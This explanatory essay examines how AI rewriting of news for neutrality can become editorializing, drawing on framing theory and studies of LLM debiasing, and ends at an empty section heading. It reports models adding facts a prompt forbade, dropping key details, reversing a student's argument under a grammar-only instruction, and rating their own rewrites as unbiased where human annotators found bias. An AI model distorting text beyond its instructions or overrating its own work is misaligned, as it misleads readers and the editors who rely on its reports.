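# When AI rewriting of news for neutrality becomes editorializing

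## Media bias, framing and automated neutral rewriting

Neutral rewriting, or debiasing, means using a language model to reword a news text to make it less biased. The text can be a headline, a paragraph or a whole article, and the new version should report the same events in more even language. The practice draws on communication research, which has studied slant in the news for decades, and on computational linguistics, where researchers first built programs to find slanted words and later to replace them.

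*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 opinion piece from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, titled "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". Feroz and Kunst asked OpenAI's o3-mini to reword the headline with less emotional intensity, in a style suited to conservatives. The model returned "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination".

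The new headline replaces "attack" with "stance" and presents a flat assertion as someone's view, without identifying whose. The teaser under the headline changed more. MSNBC's writer described an executive order aimed at making it easier for businesses to discriminate in hiring. In the new teaser, the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations", which "could permit" discrimination. The original headline and teaser don't mention simplifying anything, and the prompt had forbidden the model to add facts.

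Feroz and Kunst also had the model make a gentler version through a word-level edit, which substitutes milder words and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged: "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". The version with "viewed as" is a reframing edit, in which the model restructures the sentence and may shift its emphasis, actor, cause or certainty. Even the word-level edit is somewhat misleading, because "criticism" suggests only speech and an executive order is an act of government. When Feroz and Kunst showed 87 Republican or conservative raters the word-swapped headlines beside the originals, 24 percent of the judgments were that some factual claim had changed.

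### Kinds of media bias

Bias can enter the news before anyone writes a sentence. In *Media bias in presidential elections*, D'Alessio and Allen (2000) pooled 59 studies of American campaigns since 1948 and distinguished three kinds of bias. Gatekeeping bias is a preference for stories from one party, coverage bias concerns how much attention each party gets, and statement bias concerns how favorable that attention is. They found no significant bias in the newspaper industry as a whole, almost none in newsmagazines, and small, probably insubstantial coverage and statement biases in network television. These averages can hide outlets that lean in opposite directions, and they describe an older media system. Later research reviewed by Feroz and Kunst found that the big cable networks were moving apart ideologically, and faster after the 2016 election.

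A model that rewrites a single article mostly affects statement bias. It can also alter coverage within the article, since cutting or moving a passage changes how much space each side gets, but it cannot supply stories that editors rejected.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, distinguish two kinds of bias within an article. Informational bias comes from the choice of what to include, and lexical bias from the choice of words. They illustrate both with headlines about the same events from outlets of different leanings. When President Trump put a hold on military aid to Ukraine, a right-leaning outlet reported the administration's claim that the aid had stalled "over corruption concerns", which Lee and colleagues class as speculative extra information. After a shooting in Portland, one outlet wrote of a "suspect" and a "protester" where another wrote of a "gunman" and a "victim".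 Changing words could remove much of the bias in the Portland headlines, but neutralizing the Ukraine headline requires deciding whether the corruption claim belongs in the story at all, which is an editorial decision whether a person or an AI makes it.

### Framing

Scholars have never agreed on one meaning of "framing". Druckman (2001) lists several, including Todd Gitlin's 1980 definition, in which frames consist of "little tacit theories about what exists, what happens, and what matters". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing more exactly as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a "particular problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation". Information is salient when an audience is likely to notice it, find meaning in it and remember it. Writers make it more salient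 by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American coverage of foreign news. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side. A single sentence can serve several of these functions, though many sentences serve none.

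The MSNBC teaser shows how easily a rewrite can change what a story treats as the problem, cause or remedy. In the original, the problem is discrimination in hiring and the cause is a presidential order. In o3-mini's version, the order becomes a remedy for hiring rules that are presumably too complicated, and discrimination a possible side effect.

Entman also argued that what a frame omits may guide the audience as much as what it includes. He noted that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not challenge it. For Entman, a balanced story makes two or more interpretations equally salient. An AI rewrite can remove every loaded word from an article and still fall well short of that standard.

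Researchers also distinguish equivalence framing from emphasis framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, an encyclopedia entry, defines equivalence framing as presenting logically equivalent information in different ways. The standard example is Kahneman and Tversky's imaginary disease, which threatens 600 lives. Most people chose a program when told it would save 200 people, but rejected the same program when told 400 would die. Emphasis framing stresses different facts. Entman cites survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health.

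Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar distinguish equivalence framing, which manipulates how information is presented, from emphasis framing, which manipulates its content. If they are right, a rewrite that shifts the emphasis from one fact to another changes what the article communicates, even if each sentence is still true. Strict equivalence is also rarer in news than in laboratory puzzles. "200 saved" and "400 dead" follow from each other by subtraction, but neither "attack" nor "stance" implies the other.

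### Loaded words and words that presuppose

The main account of word-level bias draws on Wikipedia, whose policy requires editors to write from a neutral point of view. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) studied edits that editors had justified by that policy and found two classes of bias. Framing bias comes from subjective or one-sided words, such as "McMansions" for large new houses. Framing bias in this sense is much narrower than Entman's "frame", which can run through a whole article without one such word. Epistemological bias comes from words that make a proposition more or less believable, often by presupposing it. In a sample of 100 edits, 57 dealt with framing bias and 43 with epistemological bias.

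| Class | Cue | Before the edit | After the edit | Edits in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | One-sided term | "liberated" the eastern half of Jerusalem | "captured" | 38 |
| Framing | Subjective intensifier | "fantastic" reproductions | "accurate" | 19 |
| Epistemological | Entailment (one word implies another, and more) | "murdered" three policemen | "killed" | 25 |
| Epistemological | Assertive verb (sets how certain a statement sounds) | "claimed" | "stated" | 11 |
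| Epistemological | Hedge | a "possibly higher" standard of living | "higher" | 4 |
| Epistemological | Factive verb (presupposes that what follows is true) | research "revealed" | "indicated" | 3 |

A writer can introduce epistemological bias by presupposing something contested or by casting doubt on something that everyone competent accepts. "Revealed" is therefore fair when reliable sources agree on what came to light, but biased when only one camp believes it. A program that always replaces "revealed" with "claimed" will correct some sentences and damage others. Telling them apart requires knowledge beyond the sentence itself. Likewise, "viewed as" in the Civil Rights Act headline is a fair qualification if the effect of the order is in dispute, but misleading if the effect is plain.

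Even finding the biased word in a sentence is hard. In the 2013 work, people 37 percent of the time and the program 34 percent of the time picked out the word that Wikipedia's editors had changed, according to *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

### How a model neutralizes a text

With a current language model, the user needs no special training data, only a prompt, which can be as short as one sentence. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*, Baris Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) used a one-sentence prompt telling the model to remove subjective language and discriminatory undertones from a news sentence without changing its meaning.

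Feroz and Kunst wrote longer prompts that give, in order, the task, eight numbered rules, the answer format, and three worked examples followed by the headline to rewrite. The rules forbid the model to add, delete or reorder facts. The model must keep legitimate criticism and lower only its intensity, make at most two edits per sentence unless more are strictly necessary, and leave no doubt whether an outcome is good or bad.

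Their two prompts share those rules but allow different depths of editing. One permits only the replacement of charged words with milder synonyms. The other also allows the model to restructure sentences and use passive constructions "if this helps reduce perceived bias", and specifies a conservative communication style. One of its worked examples changes "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" to "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". This removes both the danger and the people facing it, so the prompt in effect teaches the model to reframe headlines as well as soften their wording.

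In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) built a loop to detect and reduce racial bias in whole articles. They split more than 30,000 American crime stories into paragraphs and had models score each paragraph's bias as 0 (negligible), 1 (moderate) or 2 (extreme). GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote paragraphs that had scored 1 or 2, and then both the model and human annotators scored the new versions. With the strongest of three prompts, GPT-4o mini found no remaining bias in 86.4 percent of the paragraphs that had been extreme, while the human annotators found none in only 44.8 percent. A loop that relied on the model's own scores would therefore have stopped while many paragraphs were still biased by the human standard.

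The three prompts also differ in what they count as bias. The mildest covers only the reporter's own language. The other two also cover quotations, which the model has to paraphrase where they contain biased language. Under the strongest prompt, the model must replace a statement that a person used racial slurs toward a named group with "The individual made inappropriate comments", and must focus on actions rather than motives where the motive is itself a bias. Kuo and colleagues defend this by assuming that their users are sensitive to biased language from any source. Such readers may welcome the result, but as a report of a hate incident it leaves out most of the news, even though the same prompt requires the model to keep all factual information.

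### From Wikipedia edits to general-purpose models

Automatic neutralizing began as a kind of translation, from biased sentences into neutral ones. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) introduced the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, about 180,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia revisions made between 2004 and 2019. Each pair shows a sentence before and after an editor removed bias. The researchers added demographic bias, such as the presumption that every programmer is a man, to the two classes of bias that Recasens and colleagues had described.

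One of their two systems works in two stages. A detector reads the sentence and gives each word *i* a probability *pᵢ* that it is biased. An editing network represents each word as a list of numbers, *hᵢ*, and the system adds to it a learned signal *v* in proportion to that probability:

*h′ᵢ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v*

The editing model tends to copy a word almost unchanged when its probability of being biased is near zero, and a high probability gives the model a strong signal to change the word. The system turned "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" into "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician". "Exposed" presupposes that McCain is unprincipled, whereas "described" reports only that someone thinks so. On test sentences, the output matched the Wikipedia editor's version 45.8 percent of the time.

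In these experiments, Pryzant and colleagues used only pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. This made the problem tractable and kept the program's edits small. The program had no examples of changing which fact a story leads with.

Three years later, Lee and colleagues worked on whole articles rather than single sentences. AllSides, an American website, shows articles on the same event from left, right and center outlets, alongside a neutral summary that its experts write. Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 such sets and trained models to produce the summary from the three articles. They stress that "center" does not mean free of bias. Summarizing requires selecting what to keep, so the models determined content as well as wording. Lee and colleagues also observed that content the models invented could be politically slanted as well as false.

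General-purpose models then made special training unnecessary, and they made larger edits. Baris Schlicht and colleagues had expert news editors grade rewrites of 50 biased news sentences by three chat models and by T5, an older model the researchers had trained on the Wikipedia pairs. The editors judged the text fully unbiased in 86 percent of cases for Llama 2, 84 percent for ChatGPT, 62 percent for GPT-4 and 34 percent for T5. But T5 fully preserved the facts in 78 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for ChatGPT, 24 percent for GPT-4 and 16 percent for Llama 2. In one sentence, the reporter had written that state and local officials "blind-sided" the Trump administration by agreeing to take refugees. GPT-4 changed this to say that the officials "have chosen to accept refugees", which removed the loaded word but also the information that the decision caught the administration by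 surprise.

That test used only fifty sentences, and the models are now several generations old. But Ashkinaze and colleagues saw a related pattern when they compared GPT-4 with Wikipedia's editors. GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the editors had removed, but it also made many changes that they had not. It added more than it removed, while the editors mostly deleted, and a human editor would have to check each addition.

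### Newsrooms, reader apps and platforms

Journalists helped build at least one of these tools, BiasBlocker, a prototype tool for editing news. Its team included editors and technologists from the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, ABC News in Australia, and ARIJ, a network of Arab investigative reporters. The editors wanted it to remove bias without adding facts or dropping anything vital, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact and respecting the author's style. They worried that heavy rewriting would discourage less experienced writers.

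*AutoJourn* (2026) describes a research app for news readers that combines news search and summaries from several perspectives with a neutralizing step. A model trained on the Wikipedia pairs makes the edits, with a general-purpose model as a fallback. The reported reduction in bias is 91.5 percent with the fallback and 84.7 percent without it. The rewrites also score about 0.93 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference version, but this is weaker evidence of fidelity than it appears. In Pryzant and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia sentences, copying the biased sentence unchanged scored 0.91, because a neutral version usually differs from its source by only a word or two.

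Kuo and colleagues propose two further uses: a writing aid that warns journalists about biased language as they type, and a browser extension that rewords articles for the reader. A journalist sees the original and can refuse the edit, but a reader with the extension may see only the reworded version.

Platforms could reach many more people with much shorter texts. Feroz and Kunst write that newsrooms and platforms are considering generative AI to depoliticize content or widen their audiences. They chose headlines for their experiments partly because many people read nothing else. An analysis of more than 35 million Facebook posts found that people had shared about 75 percent of the news links without clicking on them first. People who read only a rewritten headline would miss whatever the model removed, even if the article included it.

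## What separates a neutral edit from an editorial one

Almost every edit changes the meaning of a text a little, so the line between neutral and editorial edits has to depend on what readers conclude. Suppose one group of people reads the original, another group reads the rewrite, and both answer four questions:

- What matters most here?
- Who did it?
- Why did it happen?
- How sure are we?

If both groups give the same answers, the edit is neutral, however many words it replaced. If the answers differ, someone has to check the evidence about the event. The edit is editorial if the evidence does not support the change in answers.

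Without the condition about evidence, every correction would count as editorial. If a story reports that a suspect confessed but the police have no record of it, deleting the claim changes what readers believe and also improves the story.

The first three questions follow from Entman's account of framing, which centers on salience and on how a text explains causes. The fourth covers what Recasens and colleagues called epistemological bias. Entman's other two functions, moral judgment and remedy, have no separate questions because whom readers blame and what they think should be done depend largely on who acted and why.

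Journalists have used a narrower definition. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organizations grade AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The BBC-EBU report defines editorialization as adding words that imply a viewpoint or value judgment absent from the cited source. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and attributed this to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The journalists found 141 significant cases in 2,221 answers that drew on their organizations' work, or 6 percent. The rate ranged from 2 percent at one organization to 15 percent at another.

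The 6 percent figure comes from assistants answering questions, so it doesn't estimate how often a rewrite editorializes. The definition also counts only additions. The same journalists graded omissions separately, under "context," and found significant problems in 14 percent of answers. Under the four questions, an addition and an omission count equally if they lead readers to the same unsupported conclusion.

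### One sentence, four edits

In an invented example, a news story includes the sentence "The housing agency threw 40 families out of their homes on Monday after losing the records of their rent payments." The families had paid, and the agency's own audit confirms that it evicted them because it lost the records. A model then edits the sentence four times, each time starting from the previous version.

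| Edit | Resulting sentence | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Milder word | The housing agency evicted 40 families on Monday after losing the records of their rent payments. | None |
| Added sourcing phrase | The housing agency evicted 40 families on Monday after losing the records of their rent payments, tenants say. | How sure are we? |
| Actor removed | Forty families were evicted on Monday after the records of their rent payments were lost, tenants say. | Who did it? |
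| Detail dropped | Forty families were evicted on Monday, tenants say. | Why did it happen? What matters most here? |

Changing "threw out" to "evicted" is the kind of edit that neutral rewriting is supposed to make. It removes the contempt for the agency, and readers of either version would still say that the agency put 40 families out of their homes because it had lost their records.

Adding "tenants say" is an editorial change here because the audit has established the finding, and the phrase turns it into an allegation. Reporters often have good reason to use such phrases. If the reporter had only the tenants' word, the original sentence would have been too confident, and adding "tenants say" would correct it.

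If an edit removes the agency from a sentence about lost records, a reader may blame a landlord or a court instead. The edit is a distortion if the evidence shows that the agency lost the records. If nobody knew who had lost them, leaving the actor out would be accurate.

The last edit does the most damage and produces the blandest sentence. Many readers would guess that the families lost their homes because they hadn't paid their rent, when in fact they had. The story is now about a routine eviction instead of an agency's mistake. Yet the sentence contains no loaded words or false statements, so a program that checked only for those would not flag it.

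### Where the test is hard to apply

Replacing a strong word with a milder one can be editorial when the strong word is accurate. Wikipedia's editors have changed "murdered" to "killed", which is fair when nobody has proved intent. After a murder conviction, the same change removes something the court established. Swapping near-synonyms can also change the meaning. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". A journalist at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE called this "a very relevant nuance", according to the companion toolkit to the BBC-EBU report, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

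Softening one adjective probably changes nobody's answers, but softening thirty across an article might, even if each edit looks harmless next to the original sentence. Readers therefore need to answer the questions about whole articles as well as single sentences. People who read the same version often disagree about it, so one reader's changed answer proves little, and the comparison has to be between groups.

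The hardest of the four questions is which facts matter most. An audit can prove that the agency lost the records, but not that the loss matters more than where the families slept on Monday night, so two competent reporters might lead with different facts. A commentary from the Reynolds Journalism Institute argues that automated systems are bound to struggle with news bias because interpretation, often called "news judgment", is "intrinsic to reporting". It compares removing interpretation to removing a building's walls to see what holds up the roof.

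That argument is persuasive about what to lead with, but less so about the other three questions, which often have answers a reporter can check. For emphasis, the practical fallback is to keep the original order unless there is a reason to change it. This protects the reporter's judgment from the model, but it protects the reporter's slant equally.

Some classifications of edits treat the order of text as a matter of form. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) describes a scheme that separates meaning-preserving edits from meaning-changing ones and counts moving text as meaning-preserving, along with paraphrasing and spelling corrections. That may suit an encyclopedia, where readers look things up. In a news story, moving the audit from the opening to the twelfth paragraph would change what many readers think the story is about.

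Newsrooms have already fought over who makes such judgments. In 2025 Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, began requiring every story to pass through an AI bias-detection tool after an executive accused the newsroom of bias in covering the Trump administration. The newsroom's union, which represents more than 200 editorial staff, petitioned management to make the tool "completely voluntary", according to Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories*.

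### Faithful to the text or to the event

So far the evidence has come from an audit outside the article, but a model that rewrites a news story usually has only the story. It can be faithful to the text, to the event the text describes, or to both, and the two standards can conflict.

In the EBU toolkit, an accurate answer should both match the known facts and relay its sources correctly. One of the toolkit's examples meets only the second standard. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does, Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had relayed a 2023 CBC story correctly, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO now had 32 members.

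A rewrite can also add information. When Baris Schlicht and colleagues had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, remove bias from a sentence that mentioned someone called "Wilkens", it wrote "Judge Wilkens". The title wasn't in the original sentence, and the researchers suspect that the model had memorized it from its training data. It was correct, but an editor would have had to look it up to know that.

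The conflict matters most when the original is slanted. Suppose another reporter covers the 40 evictions, speaks only to the housing agency, and writes that it "cracked down on tenants who had failed to pay". A model can change "cracked down on" to "evicted" and stay faithful to the text, but readers will still conclude that the families owed rent. To correct that, someone has to do more reporting, by calling the tenants or getting the audit. If the model supplies the missing side from memory, it may be right, as it was about Judge Wilkens, but nobody can tell until a person checks.

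A faithful rewrite of this article would make no editorial change, because readers would answer the four questions the same way, but it still would not be neutral. The questions therefore have to be used to compare the rewrite with the original, which shows what the model changed, and with the evidence, which shows whether the result is fair. Someone who compares it only with the original will approve a one-sided story that has been reworded politely.

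Missing facts are not the only obstacle. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested whether models can remove slant when every fact they need is already on the page. Liu started with 60 English news articles of 180 to 260 words and listed between six and ten basic facts for each. A language model, GLM-5.2, then produced slanted versions in which those facts stayed the same. It used one of three methods at a time:

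- changing the evaluative words;
- changing which actor was the grammatical subject, or how prominently the text attributed statements;
- changing the order of the information, up to and including the lead.

Each method came in three strengths, and each slanted version favored or disfavored a particular actor. This produced 540 articles, with a record of every edit that slanted them.

Liu gave these articles to three recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6. Each model first reported any slant it could find in an article. It then used the report to rewrite the article with as little framing as possible while keeping the facts, without access to the original. The rewrites scored about 0.84 out of 1 for keeping the facts, on a measure that matches words and numbers, but the models reversed only 4 to 7 percent of the planted edits.

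Liu found that models did only slightly better when they had correctly identified the problem. In the rewrites where a model had named both the method and the direction of the slant, it reversed 75 of 1,052 planted edits, about 7 percent, compared with about 5 percent in the rest. In one case, DeepSeek recognized that the order of the facts favored an actor but didn't change it. Even with the strongest slant, no model reversed as many as 9 percent of the edits.

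Under this strict measure, a rewrite gets no credit for offsetting a planted edit elsewhere in the article, so the remaining slant may be smaller than these figures suggest. The slant was also artificial, and the prompt told the models to preserve attribution and the actors' roles, which may have made them cautious. Still, the gap between 0.84 and 0.07 is too large for these limitations to fully explain, so a rewrite can score well for factual accuracy and leave most of the slant in place.

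### How machine rewrites compare with editors' work

If fidelity to the text is not enough, another possible standard is what a good editor would have done. To apply this standard, Ashkinaze and colleagues took 200 Wikipedia edits that an editor had flagged as biased and then fixed, and had GPT-4 fix the same passages using a prompt based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. GPT-4 either rewrote the passage directly or, in a method known as constitutional AI, critiqued it first and then revised it in light of the critique. The researchers ran both methods with and without an instruction to change only what was necessary, which gave 800 rewrites.

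GPT-4 made 79 percent of the editors' removals, but the editors had removed only 37 percent of the words it took out. Not counting common words such as "the", GPT-4 added an average of 8.0 words per passage and removed 5.8, while the editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4.

With direct rewriting, telling GPT-4 to hold back raised the share of its removals that matched the editors' from 37 to 47 percent, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it caught from 77 to 67 percent. At the other extreme, the critique method without that instruction caught 89 percent of the editors' removals, but only 29 percent of its own removals matched theirs.

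Many of the extra changes were harmless edits to grammar and style, but others altered the answers to the four questions. One passage said, in rough English, that "unfortunately" the residents of Java rarely use a certain language, especially because they think it is out of date. The Wikipedia editor fixed only the word "unfortunately". Both of GPT-4's versions fixed it too, but they also changed the reason. One replaced the reason with "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences", which explains almost nothing. The other added "possibly", though nothing in the passage justified the doubt.

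A departure from the editor's version can be an improvement. Another passage stated that a clinic offering acupuncture and herbal medicine "can treat" many health conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in the other. GPT-4 failed to match the editor, but it arguably did better on the four questions, because the passage gave no evidence that the treatments work. Ashkinaze and colleagues thought that GPT-4 had sometimes applied the neutrality policy more faithfully than the editors had. Their standard of comparison also rests on one editor's judgment of each passage, at one moment, without the surrounding article.

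They then showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by the editor and one by GPT-4, without revealing which was which. The workers chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70 percent of the time. They also chose it as the more fluent 65 percent of the time for direct rewriting and 57 percent for the critique method. In a follow-up that allowed ties, people still preferred GPT-4's version, though they rated the two as comparable in 21 percent of cases.

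The workers judged that GPT-4's direct rewrites had added information in 27 percent of cases and removed it in 41 percent, excluding changes that made the text more neutral. The figures for human editors were almost the same, 28 and 40 percent, which suggests that GPT-4's extra edits were not mostly damaging. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that most of the extra edits were needless tweaks and that few changed the substance.

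But the workers judged how neutral each passage sounded. They saw the biased original and two revisions, without the sources or the article, so they couldn't know whether "possibly" was warranted. A smoother sentence may also seem fairer, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's stylistic polish influenced the votes. Readers with strong political views may react differently, and experiments on rewritten news have tested this.

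The two news editors who worked with Baris Schlicht and colleagues were stricter. They graded rewrites of 50 biased sentences from American news articles without knowing who had published the articles. One editor graded each rewrite from 1 to 3 on five criteria, checking facts where necessary. The other reviewed the grades, and the two discussed their disagreements. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that earned the top grade.

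| Model | Free of bias | Facts kept | Meaning kept | Grammatical | Author's style kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on Wikipedia edits | 34 | 78 | 82 | 46 | 78 |
| Llama 2 | 86 | 16 | 26 | 90 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 84 | 38 | 32 | 98 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 24 | 26 | 88 | 8 |

T5's high marks for facts and meaning are less impressive than they look, because a program that returned every sentence unchanged would score 100 percent on both, and T5 left 26 percent of the sentences highly biased. The chat models' low marks are more informative. GPT-4 completely changed the meaning of only 6 percent of the sentences but partly changed it in another 68 percent, so most of its rewrites looked right but needed checking.

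Some of these changes had little to do with bias. In the sentence "When carrying a firearm, you have the ultimate power of force in your control", GPT-4 changed "the ultimate power of force" to "a significant level of potential force". The original is dramatic but not unfair to anyone, and the rewrite weakens its claim. The editors noticed that the models tended to remove wording that was merely confrontational or impolite. The models were also poor judges of the rewrites. When Baris Schlicht and colleagues had them grade the same rewrites, they gave high marks for factual accuracy where the editors had given low ones.

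The two sets of results seem to conflict. The crowdworkers saw no more lost information in GPT-4's direct rewrites than in the human ones, but the news editors found missing facts in three quarters of GPT-4's sentences. This is probably partly because only the editors checked facts. They also had no human rewrites to grade, because the collection of biased sentences came without corrected versions, so it is unclear how a good copy editor would have scored on the same scale. If human editors also lose some facts when they remove bias, as the crowdworkers believed, the chat models' marks would look less bad.

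### Newer models and better prompts

The models in both comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Better prompts can bring a rewrite closer to an editor's. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, itself a 2024 model, neutralize Wikipedia sentences with prompts ranging from a bare instruction to one that explained the neutrality policy and gave five examples of editors' work. For English sentences, word overlap with the editors' versions, measured by BLEU, rose from 0.34 with the bare instruction to 0.55 with the examples. But a classifier trained to recognize neutral style rated about 90 percent of the sentences neutral with the bare instruction and 91 percent with the examples. The examples seem to have made the model edit more like Wikipedia's editors without making its sentences much more neutral.

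*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, on essays instead of news. The 86 student essays, from 2021, were about self-driving cars. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The researchers gave the models the same first drafts and comments, and asked for edits ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

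The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. All three models made larger changes, and in a similar direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent.

One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude-haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported the conclusion, and made the conclusion more certain by dropping "perhaps". Another student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". In a general revision, gpt-5-mini changed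 this to a "fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new version omits the woman and describes the car as involved in a collision rather than as causing a death.

The essays were arguments, and the experts' comments invited changes of substance, so the rates may not apply to news. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured the shifts in meaning partly with numerical representations of text, which can register a change of style as a change of meaning. But the students had the same comments and changed their essays much less, and an instruction to "correct the grammar" does not permit a model to reverse someone's argument.

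A person who reviews such edits needs to know more than the rules. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used language models in their work. Experienced editors knew how to bring a model's text into line with the site's policies, and other editors generally received the results well. Newcomers had access to the same models and policies, but they often lacked the unwritten knowledge needed to judge the model's output, and other editors rejected their contributions. A news reader who uses a neutralizing tool would face the same problem.

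## Salience: what a rewrite makes prominent, plays down or leaves out

A model can change what readers take to be the main point of a story without writing a false sentence. In another invented example, a local paper reports that a man shouting anti-Muslim slurs smashed a bakery's window on Saturday night. The bakery belongs to a Syrian family who live upstairs, and the attack was the third on the shop this year. Police arrested a suspect on Sunday. A model then rewrites the story in calmer language and changes which facts are prominent.

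| What changes | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Man shouting anti-Muslim slurs smashes bakery window | Police arrest man over broken bakery window |
| Order | Opens with the attack and the slurs | Opens with the arrest and reaches the slurs in the last paragraph |
| Length | Four sentences on the two earlier attacks | One clause mentioning "previous incidents" |
| Quotation | "My children are afraid to sleep here," the owner said | The owner expressed concern |
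| General term for a specific one | "anti-Muslim slurs" | "offensive remarks" |

If the original is accurate, so is everything in the right-hand column. But readers of the original learn of a run of attacks on a Muslim family, while readers of the rewrite learn of some vandalism that the police have dealt with. The two groups would differ on what matters most in the story. They would probably also differ on why it happened, because "offensive remarks" no longer indicates a motive.

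Replacing a specific term with a general one, such as "anti-Muslim slur" with "offensive remark", is hard to catch because the original sentence implies the new one, but not the reverse. An editor who checks whether the original supports each sentence of the rewrite will find that it does. To find the loss, the editor has to check whether each fact in the original is still in the rewrite. Even that won't catch a change of order, since reordering removes no facts.

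Any one of these changes could be ordinary editing. A shorter story has to leave something out, and many editors would lead with the arrest because it is the latest news. The rewrite becomes editorializing because all five changes play down the anti-Muslim element, and no evidence suggests that the paper had overemphasized it.

### How much emphasis affects readers

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports the classic experiment on emphasis. Each participant watched one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. One story presented the rally as a free speech issue, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment that used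 a simulated electronic news service.

Nelson and colleagues also looked at how the frame influenced opinion. They found that it affected how important participants considered public order to be, but not how readily they thought of free speech relative to public order. The second measure tested whether a story about free speech might influence opinion simply by bringing free speech to mind.

The difference is easier to see if an opinion is a weighted sum of considerations, as psychologists often assume:

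*opinion = w₁ · s + w₂ · d*

Here *s* is how strongly a person thinks free speech counts in favor of allowing the rally, and *d* is how strongly the risk of disorder counts against it. The weights *w₁* and *w₂* are the importance the person gives to each, and a rewrite can alter them even if it keeps every fact. Suppose a person has *s* = 4 and *d* = −5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, and the person narrowly favors allowing the rally. If the weights are swapped, the sum is 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4, and the same person opposes it without having changed their mind about any fact.

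Reporters also choose between such frames in routine coverage. *Race and Police Brutality* (Fridkin, Wintersieck and colleagues, 2017) examined every news article published over three months about a violent confrontation between a white police officer and an African American woman. The coverage relied on three frames: police brutality, law and order, and race. A reporter could write an accurate story using any of them, and a model that tones one down makes the others relatively more prominent.

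Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. By the usual convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation. If opinions followed a bell curve, about 69 percent of the people who saw one frame would then be more favorable than the average person who saw the other.

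The effects on opinion were also small in more realistic experiments, in which people saw competing frames. Dennis Chong and James Druckman had similarly found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that competing frames weaken each other. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that political elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but only within limits.

A single rewritten article probably has an even smaller effect. Researchers usually write their frames to contrast sharply, while a model asked to soften a story tends to shift its emphasis only slightly.

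Competition between frames keeps framing effects small, and a tool that rewrites everything a person reads may remove some of it. Someone who follows both a liberal and a conservative outlet normally meets competing frames, but if the same prompt rewords both outlets, it may play down the same things in each. The same can happen inside one article. In a crime story based on a police statement, a quotation from the victim may be the only rival account of what matters, and a paraphrase such as "the owner expressed concern" is too weak to compete with the police account.

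### Emphasis in summaries by models and by people

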